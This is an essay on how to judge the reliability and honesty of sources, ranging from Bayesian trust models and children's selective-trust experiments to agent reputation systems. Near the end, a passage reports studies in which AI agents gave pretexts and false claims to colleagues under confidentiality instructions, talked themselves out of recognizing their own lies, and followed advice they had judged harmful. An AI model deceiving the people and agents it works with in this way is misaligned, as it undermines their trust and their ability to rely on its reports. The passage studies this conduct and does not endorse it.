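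Bovens and Hartmann's model leaves out the possibility that a source is anti-reliable, so that its word counts against the claim. In the model, a yes from the worst possible source leaves belief unchanged. But participants in other experiments seem to have treated unreliable sources as anti-reliable. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), people rated how convincing they found a claim from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. One claim was that Valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the source was either a nurse or a drug addict. Reliable sources raised ratings by 1.8 points on average, while unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. In a repeat with different participants, the changes were +2.2 and −1.7.

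The experiments don't exclude a simpler explanation. People may have given the claim some credit at first because they assumed a sensible person had made it, then withdrawn that credit when they learned it came from the addict. That would lower the rating even if they thought the addict was only guessing.

Collins and colleagues also tested whether a claim changes how reliable people think its source is. Expected claims raised the source's perceived reliability by about half a point in both the original study and the replication. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1 points in the original but only 0.2 in the replication, a drop too small to distinguish from no change.

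### A whole range of reliabilities

Other models define an unreliable source differently from Bovens and Hartmann's. In one, which its developers describe on the website of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, the source leans toward yes but still says no some of the time, so its reports keep some connection with the truth. The model Erik Olsson developed with Staffan Angere goes further by allowing every reliability x from 0 to 1, where x is the probability that a report is correct. A source with x = 1 is always right, one with x = 0.5 is randomizing, and one with x = 0 is always wrong, or perfectly anti-reliable. You hold a probability distribution over x, which gives more weight to the values you think more likely.

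Let P be your current belief in the claim and m the average of your distribution over x. When the source says yes, the model makes two changes:

new belief = mP / [mP + (1 − m)(1 − P)]

new weight on x = old weight × [xP + (1 − x)(1 − P)] / [mP + (1 − m)(1 − P)]

The first is Bayes' rule with m as the hit rate and 1 − m as the false-positive rate. If m is below one half, a yes lowers belief in the claim. The second gives more weight to the values of x that made the report more probable, so if you think the claim is unlikely, a yes moves weight toward low values of x. After a no, P and 1 − P change places.

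Simulations often start with a distribution whose weight rises in proportion to x, which has an average of two-thirds. It suits someone who expects a stranger to be right more often than not but doesn't rule out any level of reliability. Suppose you start with this distribution, believe that B fails 10% of the time, and repeatedly hear the same stranger say that B failed.

| Yes reports from one source | Belief, updating after each report | Trust (average x), updating after each report | Belief, weighing all reports together |
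|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 67% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 55% | 18% |
| 2 | 21% | 47% | 25% |
| 3 | 19% | 41% | 31% |
| 4 | 14% | 36% | 36% |

After the second report, your trust in the stranger is below one half, so you consider the stranger more likely to be wrong than right. From then on, each yes makes you more confident that B delivered. If B did fail, the stranger has told you the truth four times, and you have taken it as evidence that the stranger is a liar. When you judge sources by what you already believe, a reliable source that contradicts a wrong opinion can look unreliable, and its further reports then strengthen that opinion.

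The last column shows that Bayes' rule itself does not cause the drop in belief. It uses the same starting assumptions but considers all the reports at once, and belief never falls. After several yeses, it remains plausible either that B failed and the stranger is very reliable, or that B delivered and the stranger is very unreliable. Updating after each report keeps an average belief and an average trust but discards the connection between them. Avoiding this would require remembering every report and recalculating from the beginning each time, which is demanding for a person or a simulation with many agents.

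Even the full calculation depends on how much you trust the source at the start. If your initial distribution for a stranger's reliability is symmetrical around one half, so that you think they are as likely to be anti-reliable as reliable to any given degree, no number of yeses from them will change your belief in the claim.

### What happened in the simulations

The table shows one unlucky case. To test the method more generally, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated an agent that receives ten reports from one source and applies Olsson's equations after each. They varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 and ran each setting 1,000 times. They measured error as the squared difference between the agent's final belief and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. For comparison, they also ran an agent that kept its trust fixed at 66%.

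When both agents began with a 50% belief in the claim, they were about equally accurate, though the agent that revised its trust was slightly less accurate when the source was right more often than wrong. With anti-reliable sources, which are wrong more often than right, both agents usually ended up believing the opposite of the truth. A step-by-step version of Bovens and Hartmann's model was almost exactly as accurate as Olsson's, although it can't represent an anti-reliable source.

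Olsson's agent does not discover that a source is anti-reliable, though its equations allow for it, because a liar's reports agree with one another and with the belief they have created. Suppose that B delivered and a perfect liar says each time that B failed. If the agent starts with a 50% belief that B failed and two-thirds trust in the source, three lies raise its belief to 90% and its trust to 75%. To the agent, the lies look exactly like a perfect source's reports of a real failure. Starting with less trust doesn't solve the problem, because at an average trust of one half the reports no longer move belief.

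The agent needs some knowledge that didn't come from the source. In a second set of simulations, the researchers told it how often claims of this kind are true. If it knows that B almost never fails, it can recognize that a source that keeps reporting failures is unreliable. When the claim was almost always or almost never true, the agent's estimates of reliability came close to the correct values, and it handled anti-reliable sources better than the agent with fixed trust did. But large errors remained in much of the range. When sources were very reliable and events were very rare or very common, knowing the base rate made Olsson's agent less accurate. It relied on the base rate and largely ignored its source, so it missed the rare cases where the unexpected report was true. The Computational Model Library entry for a related model, *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, similarly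 concludes that revising trust this way can do better than a fixed guess if background knowledge is accurate enough, but otherwise fails systematically under unfavorable conditions.

Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn then put 50 agents in a network where each occasionally received evidence about a true claim and could pass on its opinion once it was at least 80% sure. Over 50 rounds, agents that revised their trust in one another at first approached the truth faster than those with fixed trust. When the evidence was right only 66% of the time, the fixed-trust agents later overtook them, because some of the networks with revisable trust split into two camps with opposite beliefs and stayed split. Each camp had come to regard the other as more likely to be wrong than right, so hearing the opposing view made it more confident. This happened even though no agent had a motive to protect its opinion.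 Von Sydow and colleagues point out that isolated agents with fixed trust would overtake all the others in the very long run, as long as their evidence is right more often than wrong, because they learn slowly but can't get caught in a feedback loop.

### Does trust need grounds of its own?

A dispute between two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, David Hume and Thomas Reid, underlies the models. Hume held that we are entitled to believe testimony because we have found by experience that reports usually match the facts. On this view, now called *reductionism*, your own reasons for trusting the report justify your belief. Reid held that we are entitled to believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. He argued that if we first needed reasons to trust a report, most people could find no reason to believe "the thousandth part of what is told them".

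Faulkner (2002), in *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony*, sets out the modern form of Reid's argument, which Michael Dummett and C. A. J. Coady have defended in different versions. It holds that we mostly have no reasons for accepting testimony, and where we have some, they are usually too weak. If we needed reasons, we would know very little of what we think we know. But we know a great deal from testimony, so we must be justified in accepting it without reasons.

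Faulkner rejects the first two steps. When you accept a doctor's diagnosis, you may not go through any argument, but you believe that doctors are usually right about medicine and that this person is a doctor. If you learn that their qualifications are forged, you stop believing the diagnosis, which suggests that you were relying on those beliefs. Even with a stranger in an occupied country in wartime, you notice whether they seem suspicious, contradict themselves or are too eager to be believed. Past experience has taught you which of these signs matter. Faulkner claims only that we usually have such reasons and that they can be good evidence, and he leaves open whether they are what justifies the belief.

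A follower of Reid could reply that the reasons themselves rest on testimony. You probably learned mainly from other people that doctors are reliable, and you have checked few diagnoses yourself. Belief-based updating looked promising for Hume's side because it might let you work out how reliable your sources are, and so justify trusting them, by comparing what they say with what you already think, without checking the facts. The simulations count heavily against this. When the agent had nothing else to go on, revising its trust gained it almost nothing, and it couldn't recognize a consistent liar. Independent grounds for trust have to come from outside the reports, either from checking outcomes or from accurate knowledge of how often such claims are true.

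The same results partly support Reid. An agent must start with some trust to learn anything from its source, and one that trusts moderately and never changes its mind about the source does as well as one that keeps reassessing it. But this works only where sources are right more often than wrong, and an agent whose trust is fixed can't find out whether they are. Reid thought that nature had made people truthful as well as trusting, which would make sources right more often than wrong. But a particular stranger at the depot may have a reason to lie about B, and trusting strangers by default doesn't establish whether this one is reliable.

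## Telling an ignorant source from a deceptive one

Suppose the stranger at the depot gate has sent you to the wrong loading bay several times. They may not know where B's trucks park, or they may know and want to keep you away. As with A's record, a single reliability score can't distinguish these cases. In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012) described a source by two traits, knowledge and helpfulness, to explain how young children decide whom to believe.

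### From two traits to one report

Say B's truck is in one of four bays and you ask the stranger which. Write k = 1 if the stranger knows and k = 0 if not, and h = 1 if they want to help you and h = −1 if they want to mislead you. (Earlier sections used h for other quantities.) The report comes about in two steps:

- The stranger forms a belief, b. If k = 1, b is the truth. If k = 0, b is a guess, and each of the n options has probability 1/n.
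- The stranger chooses a report, given b and h. A helpful source names the bay it believes is right, and an unhelpful one names one of the others.

You hear only the report, so to find its probability you add up over everything the source might have believed:

P(report | truth, k, h) = Σ over b of P(report | b, h) × P(b | truth, k)

Bayes' rule then gives you the truth and both traits together:

P(truth, k, h | report) ∝ P(report | truth, k, h) × P(truth) × P(k) × P(h)

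When a stranger tells you about a truck you can already see, you learn only about the stranger. If you can't see the truck but know the person well, their report mostly gives you information about the truck.

In the 2012 version, the source also considers what you will conclude from each possible report, and P(report | b, h) is proportional to P(b | report, h) raised to the power h. A helpful source therefore favors reports that lead you to share its belief, and an unhelpful one favors reports that lead you away from it. When the report just names one option, this is close to the simple rule above, which *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) uses. The 2012 version could also describe a source that misleads by choosing what to show you, which even preschoolers can do. In *Controlling the message*, children chose a pair of blocks to show someone.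 Of the 32 told to deceive, 18 chose the best pair for creating the false belief, and of the 32 told to teach, 20 chose the best pair for conveying the truth.

With the simple rule and four bays, the sources differ as follows.

| Source | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| Knows and wants to help | 100% |
| Knows and wants to mislead | 0% |
| Doesn't know and wants to help | 25% |
| Doesn't know and wants to mislead | 25% |

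In the last row, the source is wrong about the bay three times in four. It then names one of the other three bays, which is right a third of the time, so its overall accuracy is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The same cancellation happens with any number of options. You therefore can't work out an ignorant source's intentions from its record, however long it is.

### Why constant error takes knowledge

A source must know the truth to avoid it reliably, because someone who guesses will sometimes be right by luck. A source guessing between two options has a 1/32 chance, or 3%, of giving five wrong answers in a row. An informed liar who always misleads is certain to give five wrong answers, so the likelihood ratio is 32 in favor of the liar. With four options, a guesser gives five wrong answers in a row 24% of the time, and the ratio is only about 4. It would take twelve wrong answers with four options to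 provide evidence about as strong as five with two options.

The table shows the probability that a source is an informed liar, for a listener who starts out 60% sure that the source knows the answers. The source's knowledge and helpfulness stay fixed here, but in the full model a source can be knowledgeable or helpful on some occasions and not on others.

| Wrong answers in a row | Two options, 60% sure it is helpful | Two options, 90% sure | Four options, 60% sure | Four options, 90% sure |
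|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 6% | 24% | 6% |
| 1 | 55% | 23% | 44% | 17% |
| 3 | 83% | 55% | 59% | 26% |
| 5 | 95% | 83% | 72% | 39% |

The argument assumes that an ignorant source guesses at random. But an honest guard might number the four bays from the wrong end. He would call bay 1 bay 4 and bay 2 bay 3, so he would be wrong every time, and five errors in a row would be as certain from him as from the liar. Constant error shows that a source's reports depend on the truth, but not that the source means to mislead. With four bays you might still tell the guard from the liar, because the guard always makes the same swap while the model's liar spreads its answers over all the wrong bays. With two bays there is only one wrong answer, so you would need a change of stakes or a look at the guard's map to tell them apart.

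The size of a source's errors can also help distinguish ignorance from deception. Someone who doesn't know what a lion is called is more likely to guess "tiger" than "clock", so Eaves and Shafto assumed that an ignorant source's guesses cluster around the truth. The larger the errors, the more they suggest that the source is unhelpful rather than honestly ignorant. Eaves and Shafto used this assumption to model an experiment by Einav and Robinson, in which two people usually got the names of animals wrong but one was further off. Six- and seven-year-olds preferred the person with the smaller errors, while four- and five-year-olds had no preference. I would not rely on this against a capable liar, who has good reason to choose a plausible falsehood.

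A liar can also evade the test by sometimes telling the truth. With two options, an informed source that lies half the time has the same record as a guesser. With four, it must lie three-quarters of the time and spread its lies evenly across the wrong options. If it lies less often than that, it looks like an honest source that is sometimes mistaken. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that few people always lie, and that someone who always means to mislead may sometimes tell the truth to do so. But a listener should ignore a source with a guesser's record, and then its lies achieve nothing. The liar would do better to save its lies for when they matter, as Tucker's adversary does, which makes this a problem in game theory.

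### What children do

Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four experiments on three- and four-year-olds. In one, by Pasquini and colleagues, two people named four familiar objects, such as a ball or a shoe. One person got three or four right, and the other got one or none. The child then saw an unfamiliar object and chose which person to ask for its name, or which person's answer to accept. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate person, but less strongly when one had got three right and the other one.

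Corriveau and Harris used the child's own preschool teacher and a stranger. Children began by preferring the teacher. Then one of the two named familiar objects correctly and the other named them incorrectly. Four-year-olds stayed with an accurate teacher but switched to the stranger if the teacher was the one making mistakes. The model reproduces this if the child starts out 95% sure that the teacher is knowledgeable and helpful, which is a strong prior but one that evidence can overturn. (The remaining experiment found that children side with a majority against a lone dissenter.)

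In an experiment by Mascaro and Sperber, children had to judge a puppet mainly by its intent. The puppet looked under two cups, one of which covered a piece of candy, so the children knew that it knew where the candy was. When the puppet pointed to a cup, every four-year-old chose that cup. After the experimenter warned them that the puppet was a "big liar" who always told lies, about 77% chose the other cup. Three-year-olds heard the same warning and still chose the cup the puppet pointed to.

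Across the four experiments, the model's predictions for four-year-olds correlated with their choices at 0.82. The model fit these children best when it assumed they start out 60% sure that a person is knowledgeable and 60% sure that the person is helpful. It fit three-year-olds best when it assumed they start out 90% sure that the person is helpful and hold that belief more firmly. The table above shows how much longer a listener with that prior belief takes to recognize a liar.

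This support is weaker than it sounds. Shafto and colleagues set the priors for the "big liar" by hand, to 90% knowledgeable and 10% helpful, so the model was almost certain to reverse the puppet's advice. When they fitted the model to the three-year-olds' data, they kept the prior for knowledge at the four-year-olds' value and varied only the prior for helpfulness, so the fit couldn't have shown a change in how children think about knowledge. Shafto and colleagues also note that three-year-olds may not know what "liar" means.

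In an experiment by Couillard and Woodward, an adult hid a sticker under one of two cups ten times and pointed to the empty cup each time. Three-year-olds kept choosing the empty cup even though they saw the result after every choice, while children close to four did better. The younger children did better when the adult placed a marker on the empty cup instead of pointing, perhaps because they were less sure that markers are helpful. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* points out that a child who has been misled may still trust the person. For example, a three-year-old could decide that a marker means "not here" and find the sticker without suspecting the adult of deception.

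Eaves and Shafto later applied the model to 11 studies, which they divided into 24 groups by age and method, from eight-month-old babies to adults. For each group, they tried 4,000 random sets of priors and kept the five that fitted best. They then used a statistical method called CrossCat to estimate which priors varied with age. Beliefs about helpfulness did, while beliefs about knowledge hardly changed. The fits implied that children firmly believe everyone is helpful at 18 months, but hold a less firm, more neutral belief by five and a half years.

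I find the direction of that result plausible but wouldn't put much weight on the contrast. The refit left out the "big liar" experiment because modeling what the warning meant would have required more parameters. The model is also inherently more sensitive to helpfulness. With four options and even odds on the other trait, a helpful source is right five times as often as an unhelpful one, but a knowledgeable source is right only twice as often as an ignorant one. Eaves and Shafto say their results reflect this property and also depend on including studies designed to test children's understanding of helpfulness. Children's tracking of accuracy improves too, at least past the age of four. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* pooled data from 374 children who chose between sources whose errors differed in degree. Four-year-olds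 chose to ask the more accurate source 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and seven-year-olds did so 80% of the time.

### Do children only track accuracy?

A simpler explanation is that children notice who has been right and don't think about intentions. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* leaves open what mechanism produces these preferences. Vervet and rhesus monkeys respond less to the calls of an animal that has repeatedly misled them, and *Epistemology for Beginners* argues that they could do this just by no longer learning from that caller, without representing any call as false.

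Accuracy alone explains the experiments by Pasquini and by Corriveau and Harris quite well. In an earlier comparison on three experiments, a version of the model with knowledge but no intent fitted three-year-olds' data better than the full model, though the full model fitted four-year-olds' data better. Eaves and Shafto's later refit doesn't settle which version fits better, because they used only the full model.

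The "big liar" experiment is harder to explain this way. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* notes that tracking accuracy takes a track record and some independent knowledge of the answers, but here children changed their choice after a warning. Most of them reversed the puppet's advice, whereas ignoring it would have led them to choose at random. However, a child could have taken "always tells lies" to mean "is always wrong", and reversed the answer without any idea of the puppet's motives. Olsson's model would also reverse the answers of a source whose reliability is close to zero.

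The two explanations predict different choices when the liar hasn't looked under the cups. A child who considers both knowledge and intent should ignore the puppet, because its pointing is no more accurate than chance, while a child who has only learned that the puppet is always wrong should still choose the other cup.

Other studies give some evidence that children consider intent. Eaves and Shafto cite a study by Landrum and colleagues, in which preschoolers more often accepted information from nice non-experts than from mean experts. The children may have done so because they liked the nice person, not because they expected the mean one to mislead them. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* cites research in which children began to take a wrongdoer's intention into account between the ages of three and a half and five and a half. Those who understood that other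 people can have false beliefs were more likely to see good intentions behind an accident. Children in the other experiments start to reverse a liar's advice at roughly the same age, so I think four-year-olds do use intent, but the experiments the model was built on don't prove it.

### Incentives as evidence of intent

You can ask what the source stands to gain instead of waiting for a run of errors. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) filmed 32 students describing their favorite or least favorite high school course. An instructor told each student that saying they liked the course would let them leave at once and saying they disliked it would keep them there watching a clock for another 15 minutes, or the reverse. All 32 gave the description that let them leave, which was a lie for half of them.

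Other students then judged who had lied. Guessing would have made them right half the time.

| What the judges saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Instructions and description, both with sound | 99% |
| Instructions only | 97% |
| Description only, with sound | 58% |
| Description only, silent | 51% |
| Instructions with sound, then silent description | 76% |

The last row is the most useful. Adding the silent video to the instructions lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points because judges gave weight to how the speaker looked, even though the video contained almost no information about lying.

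The 97% depends on a very favorable setting. The incentive worked on everyone, and the instructions told judges whether the course was a favorite, so they knew the truth as well as the motive. At the depot, you may know that A gains from accusing B without knowing whether B failed. A's motive makes the accusation weaker evidence, but it may still be true.

Oktar and colleagues have a formula for how much weaker, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use as their standard of rational trust. The speaker weighs your interests against their own:

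joint reward = λ × your reward + (1 − λ) × the speaker's reward

Here λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The probability that the speaker says something is proportional to exp(β × the joint reward expected if you take it at face value). The higher β is, the more consistently the speaker chooses the statement with the highest expected joint reward. You then reason backwards from what they said.

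Suppose the stranger can either recommend a new haulier to replace B or say nothing. A good haulier is worth 1 to you and a bad one −1, and the stranger may receive a commission. With β = 4, the likelihood ratio of a recommendation (good haulier to bad) is as follows.

| Speaker | No commission | Commission of 1 | Commission of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs your interests and their own equally (λ = 0.5) | 7.4 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
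| Cares mostly about you (λ = 0.9) | 37 | 25 | 12 |

A large commission makes the first speaker's recommendation almost worthless, but never turns it into evidence against the haulier. A salesman on commission doesn't mind if you get a good product. In the model with h = −1, by contrast, the source wants you to be wrong, so you should reverse its advice. Before you take a report as evidence of the opposite, you need reason to think that the source gains from your mistake and not merely from your agreement.

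Wu and colleagues tested whether language models make such allowances. They varied how close a speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker earned from a recommendation, then asked the models to rate the recommended option. Models without extended reasoning gave ratings that correlated with the formula's predictions at more than 0.78 and with people's ratings at more than 0.9. For reasoning models, the correlation with the formula was lower, at 0.32 to 0.72. On 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2, though it rose considerably when the prompt drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could rate advice as harmful and still follow it.

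Language models may also start out too charitable. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared how models and people rated the motives of a whistleblower. The models rated self-interest and intent to harm lower than people did, and duty and concern for others higher. Measurements of the models' internal activity suggested that they represented the bad motives only weakly, rather than detecting them and toning them down in the answer. Their ratings of the good motives were higher than the internal measurements supported. People's ratings aren't necessarily accurate, so the models' ratings could be closer to the truth. But if the models are too charitable, they would need more evidence before suspecting a liar, as with the 90% prior in the table of wrong answers.

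### What AI agents take as signs of a lie

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) recorded what made AI agents doubt one another in a simulated company, where they divided up work on behalf of employees. Two data scientists each privately refused to work with the same colleague because of past harassment, but one of them had to. Their agents had instructions to keep this secret, while other agents pressed them for reasons.

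In 82 such runs, a language model read each agent's reasoning and messages and listed every point where the agent came to believe another agent was being untruthful. It found 187 cases, about half firm conclusions and half suspicions.

| Kind of statement doubted | Cases |
|---|---|
| Misrepresenting what someone had said or agreed | 95 |
| False claim about the speaker's own situation | 46 |
| Pretext | 27 |
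| False claim of fact | 14 |
| Selective account | 5 |

The doubts often arose when the speaker cited an obstacle they could easily have worked around, such as a scheduling clash that affected only one proposed meeting time. The doubts also often arose when the speaker gave a reason that mirrored the doubting agent's own, used a suspicious "only" (as in only one task fitting someone's day), or appealed to a manager's decision after word had come that she had refused to decide.

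Of these, the avoidable obstacle is the best evidence of intent. If a scheduling clash is the real reason, moving the meeting should remove the objection, so an agent that still refuses has probably given a pretext. A contradiction with the record shows only that a statement is false, because the speaker may have misread the record. A mirrored reason is riskier to rely on because the agent is assuming that the other has the same secret, though in this setting that was often a good guess. In 62 of the runs, one data scientist's agent considered whether the other was avoiding the same colleague.

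The agents made 62% of their doubts public and kept the rest from their colleagues, so an agent that nobody openly challenged may still have been doubted. Taraz and colleagues did not check which doubts were correct. The agents probably missed a lot of misleading statements, because they mostly doubted statements that contradicted something, while the most common way to mislead was to give a true but secondary reason in place of the real one. Under the same confidentiality instructions, 41% of the data scientists' agents did this and 28% made false claims. Only 32 of the 187 doubts were about pretexts or selective accounts, the categories closest to this tactic.

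Even reading an agent's reasoning doesn't always show whether a false claim was a mistake or a lie. In the main experiment, which had a milder confidentiality instruction, 41 agents made false claims. Twenty of them had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, and the other 21 had read the contradicting fact but never mentioned the conflict. Of the 20, 18 argued their doubts away before sending the message, and 12 of those came to treat the claim as true. One agent noted that calling its employee strong for a task would contradict her own assessment, then concluded that it was "not a lie". In the model of Shafto and colleagues, the source's belief depends only on the truth and on what it knows, and its intentions affect only what it chooses to say. Here the agent's goal seems to have changed its belief too, so it may have believed the misleading claim when it made it.

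## Learning from a rater's track record

Sometimes you find out later whether a report was right. Suppose D, another of B's customers, gives you opinions of B and several other hauliers, and you then deal with some of them. You learn something about both the haulier and D from each delivery. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have built models that track both sellers and raters in this way for software agents, which often have to buy from sellers they have never dealt with.

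### Scoring a supplier

Most of these models begin with your own experience. Suppose B has made ten deliveries to you, eight on time and two late. You don't know B's true success rate, x, so you start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After m good deliveries and n bad ones, the probability of each value is proportional to x^m × (1 − x)^n. This is a *beta distribution*, and its average is

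expected success rate = (m + 1) / (m + n + 2)

For eight good deliveries and two bad ones, the formula gives 9/12, or 75%. This is a little below the observed 80% because the formula counts one good delivery and one bad one before any are observed. With 80 good deliveries out of 100, it gives 79%.

The two estimates are close, but the second is much more certain. The chance that B's true rate is within ten percentage points of the estimate is 58% after ten deliveries and 99% after a hundred.

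### How TRAVOS weighs an adviser

*Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) uses this kind of score in a model called TRAVOS. The agent first checks its own experience and asks for advice only if its confidence is too low. If you wanted at least 80% confidence, you would ask D, because your confidence is only 58%.

D says that B delivered on time only twice in ten attempts. If you knew that D was truthful and that B treated all customers alike, you could add D's deliveries to yours. You would then have ten on-time deliveries and ten late ones, and your estimate of the chance that B delivers on time would fall to 50%. TRAVOS makes neither assumption and checks D's track record instead.

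By the formula above, D's opinion gives an expected success rate of 3/12, or 25%. TRAVOS divides the scale into ranges, for example five ranges of 20 percentage points, and treats all opinions within a range as similar. You look up the times you used a haulier after D gave an opinion of it between 20% and 40%. If there were ten such deliveries and three were on time, they give a new beta distribution with an average of 4/12. D's accuracy, ρ, is the probability this distribution gives to the range from 20% to 40%, which here is 0.54.

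TRAVOS then pulls D's opinion toward the flat distribution, which represents knowing nothing and has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ × (D's mean − 0.5)

adjusted standard deviation = 0.289 + ρ × (D's standard deviation − 0.289)

D's mean moves from 0.25 to 0.36, and the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.20. A beta distribution with those values corresponds to about 0.8 good deliveries and 2.1 bad ones, so D's ten deliveries now count as three. When you add these reduced counts to your own, your estimate for B is 66%.

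The table shows how the result depends on D's record and on how many deliveries D claims to have seen.

| What happened after D's similar opinions | ρ | Your estimate if D says 2 of 10 were on time | Your estimate if D says 200 of 1,000 were on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record yet | 0.20 | 72% | 71% |
| 3 of 10 deliveries on time | 0.54 | 66% | 56% |
| 15 of 50 deliveries on time | 0.88 | 55% | 29% |
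| You take D at face value | 1 | 50% | 21% |

An adviser could invent a thousand deliveries to outweigh your ten. TRAVOS limits this by adjusting the standard deviation instead of the counts, which shrinks large claims much more than small ones. With a ρ of 0.54, a thousand claimed deliveries count as fewer than nine. Reports from an honest adviser who really has seen a thousand deliveries are discounted almost as heavily until you have a long record of that adviser's opinions.

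### How well it worked

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with an extended version of the Beta Reputation System, an earlier model that ignores any opinion far from the average. They simulated 101 suppliers with success rates from 0 to 100% and 20 advisers who were accurate, noisy or lying. The liars inverted the success rates, reporting 10% for a supplier whose true rate was 90%. The agent had no experience of its own with the suppliers.

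When half of the advisers lied, both models did better than an agent that always guessed 50%. TRAVOS improved as it gained experience with each adviser, while the other model never learned from past opinions. When all 20 advisers lied, both models did worse than the fixed guess, though TRAVOS was misled less because it initially gives advisers' opinions little weight.

The rival did slightly better when every adviser was noisy and the agent had dealt with each fewer than ten times. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) suggest in *TRAVOS* that this happened because the noise averaged out to zero, so the average opinion was about right and dropping the outliers removed the worst errors.

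Advice can also make you worse off while you are still learning whom to believe. In another test, half of the advisers lied and the agent had only ten past dealings with each. For a time, the agent made larger errors when it combined advice with its own experience than when it used its own experience alone. The effect disappeared with 20 dealings per adviser.

### Discard, discount or reinterpret

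The Beta Reputation System discards suspicious opinions, and TRAVOS discounts them. Both lose information if D is wrong in a consistent way. If D always reports the opposite of what happened, D's reports are as informative as an honest adviser's once you know to reverse them. But TRAVOS would reduce their weight almost to zero because they don't match later deliveries.

*Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) presents BLADE, which reinterprets advisers' opinions instead. BLADE learns how likely an adviser is to give each rating after each kind of outcome, which amounts to a confusion matrix for that adviser. In the paper's example, a buyer knows a seller who delivered on time nine times out of ten. An adviser rates that seller "unsatisfied" nine times and "satisfied" once, so the buyer infers that "unsatisfied"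 from this adviser tends to mean "on time". When the adviser is satisfied with an unknown seller nine times out of ten, the buyer concludes that the seller is usually late.

To see the arithmetic, suppose you have learned that D is satisfied after 10% of on-time deliveries and 90% of late ones. D is satisfied with 70% of a new haulier's deliveries. If t is the share that arrived on time, then

0.1t + 0.9(1 − t) = 0.7

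so t is 25%. An adviser who answers at random is satisfied equally often after both outcomes, so t drops out of the equation and the ratings tell you nothing. BLADE therefore needs no separate rule for filtering out useless advisers.

With a long record, the three approaches treat advisers as follows.

| Adviser | Discard if far from the average | Discount | Reinterpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Keeps the opinion, unless most others are wrong | Nearly full weight | Nearly full weight |
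| Random | Often drops the opinion | Very little weight | Very little weight |
| Always says the opposite | Drops the opinion, unless most others lie too | Very little weight | Reverses the opinion |
| Always one star too harsh | Depends on the cut-off | Reduced weight | Adds the star back |

Regan and colleagues tested BLADE with 20 advisers and 22 sellers, 11 of which the buyer already knew. As the share of lying advisers rose, the errors of TRAVOS and the Beta Reputation System grew, but BLADE's error stayed the same even when every adviser lied. These conditions were ideal for BLADE because the liars reversed every observation. When the advisers were noisy instead, BLADE did about as well as the other two.

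This depends as much on the known sellers as on the liar's consistency. Olsson's agent had only the reports and its own prior beliefs, so it couldn't recognize a consistent liar. BLADE can because the buyer has seen some of the outcomes for itself.

### When the supplier is erratic

Learning how D's ratings relate to outcomes is difficult because you and D each see only your own deliveries, so you never observe a delivery together with D's rating of it. If B is nearly always on time and D nearly always reports being unsatisfied, you can guess the connection. But if B is on time half the time and D reports being satisfied half the time, D could be honest, lying or rating at random.

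Teacy, Luck and colleagues argue in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation* that this is a weakness of BLADE, which tries to connect individual ratings with individual outcomes. Their model, HABIT, compares rates across suppliers. Its lower layer estimates how each supplier behaves toward you and, separately, how it behaves toward D according to D's reports. Its upper layer learns how the two sets of estimates are related. If D reports 50% for an erratic haulier and 90% for a steady one, and you find about the same rates, both reports count in D's favor. If D instead reports 10% for the steady haulier, HABIT can learn to reverse D's opinions.

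HABIT also accounts for how much evidence is behind each opinion. An honest adviser who has seen only three deliveries will often be wrong by chance, and such an error should damage their record less than a confident error based on three hundred deliveries.

In simulations, Teacy and colleagues found that HABIT was up to twice as accurate as BLADE. When half of an adviser's reports were random, BLADE did no better than an agent that ignored all the evidence, while HABIT still learned something useful.

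But HABIT's advantage depended on its starting assumptions. In one test, the adviser gave random reports but claimed 148 observations of the supplier. The agent had only seven observations of its own for each supplier it knew. When the agent knew few suppliers, a version of HABIT with no initial opinion about advisers mistook coincidences for a real connection and did worse than if it had ignored the adviser. A version that initially assumed advice was worthless avoided this mistake, but it learned more slowly from good advisers.

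### Why disagreement is a poor test

*Endogenous discounting* means ignoring a report, or giving it less weight, because it differs from other reports or from your own experience. In *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) argue that this is a form of confirmation bias. *Exogenous discounting* relies on other information about the source, such as a record of its past accuracy.

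Their illustration divides a supplier's quality into ten intervals. Each adviser names the right interval with probability 50% and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong ones at random. A report therefore makes the interval it names nine times as likely relative to each of the others. Suppose two advisers name the lowest interval and a third names the eighth. Bayes' rule gives these weights:

- The lowest interval has 9 × 9 = 81.
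- The eighth has 9.
- Each of the other eight has 1, for a total of 98.

You should be 83% confident in the lowest interval and 9% confident in the eighth. If you reject any report that names an interval you consider less than 5% likely, you reject the third report, because after the first two the eighth interval has a probability of 1/90, or about 1%. You then stay 90% confident in the lowest interval, which is more than the evidence supports.

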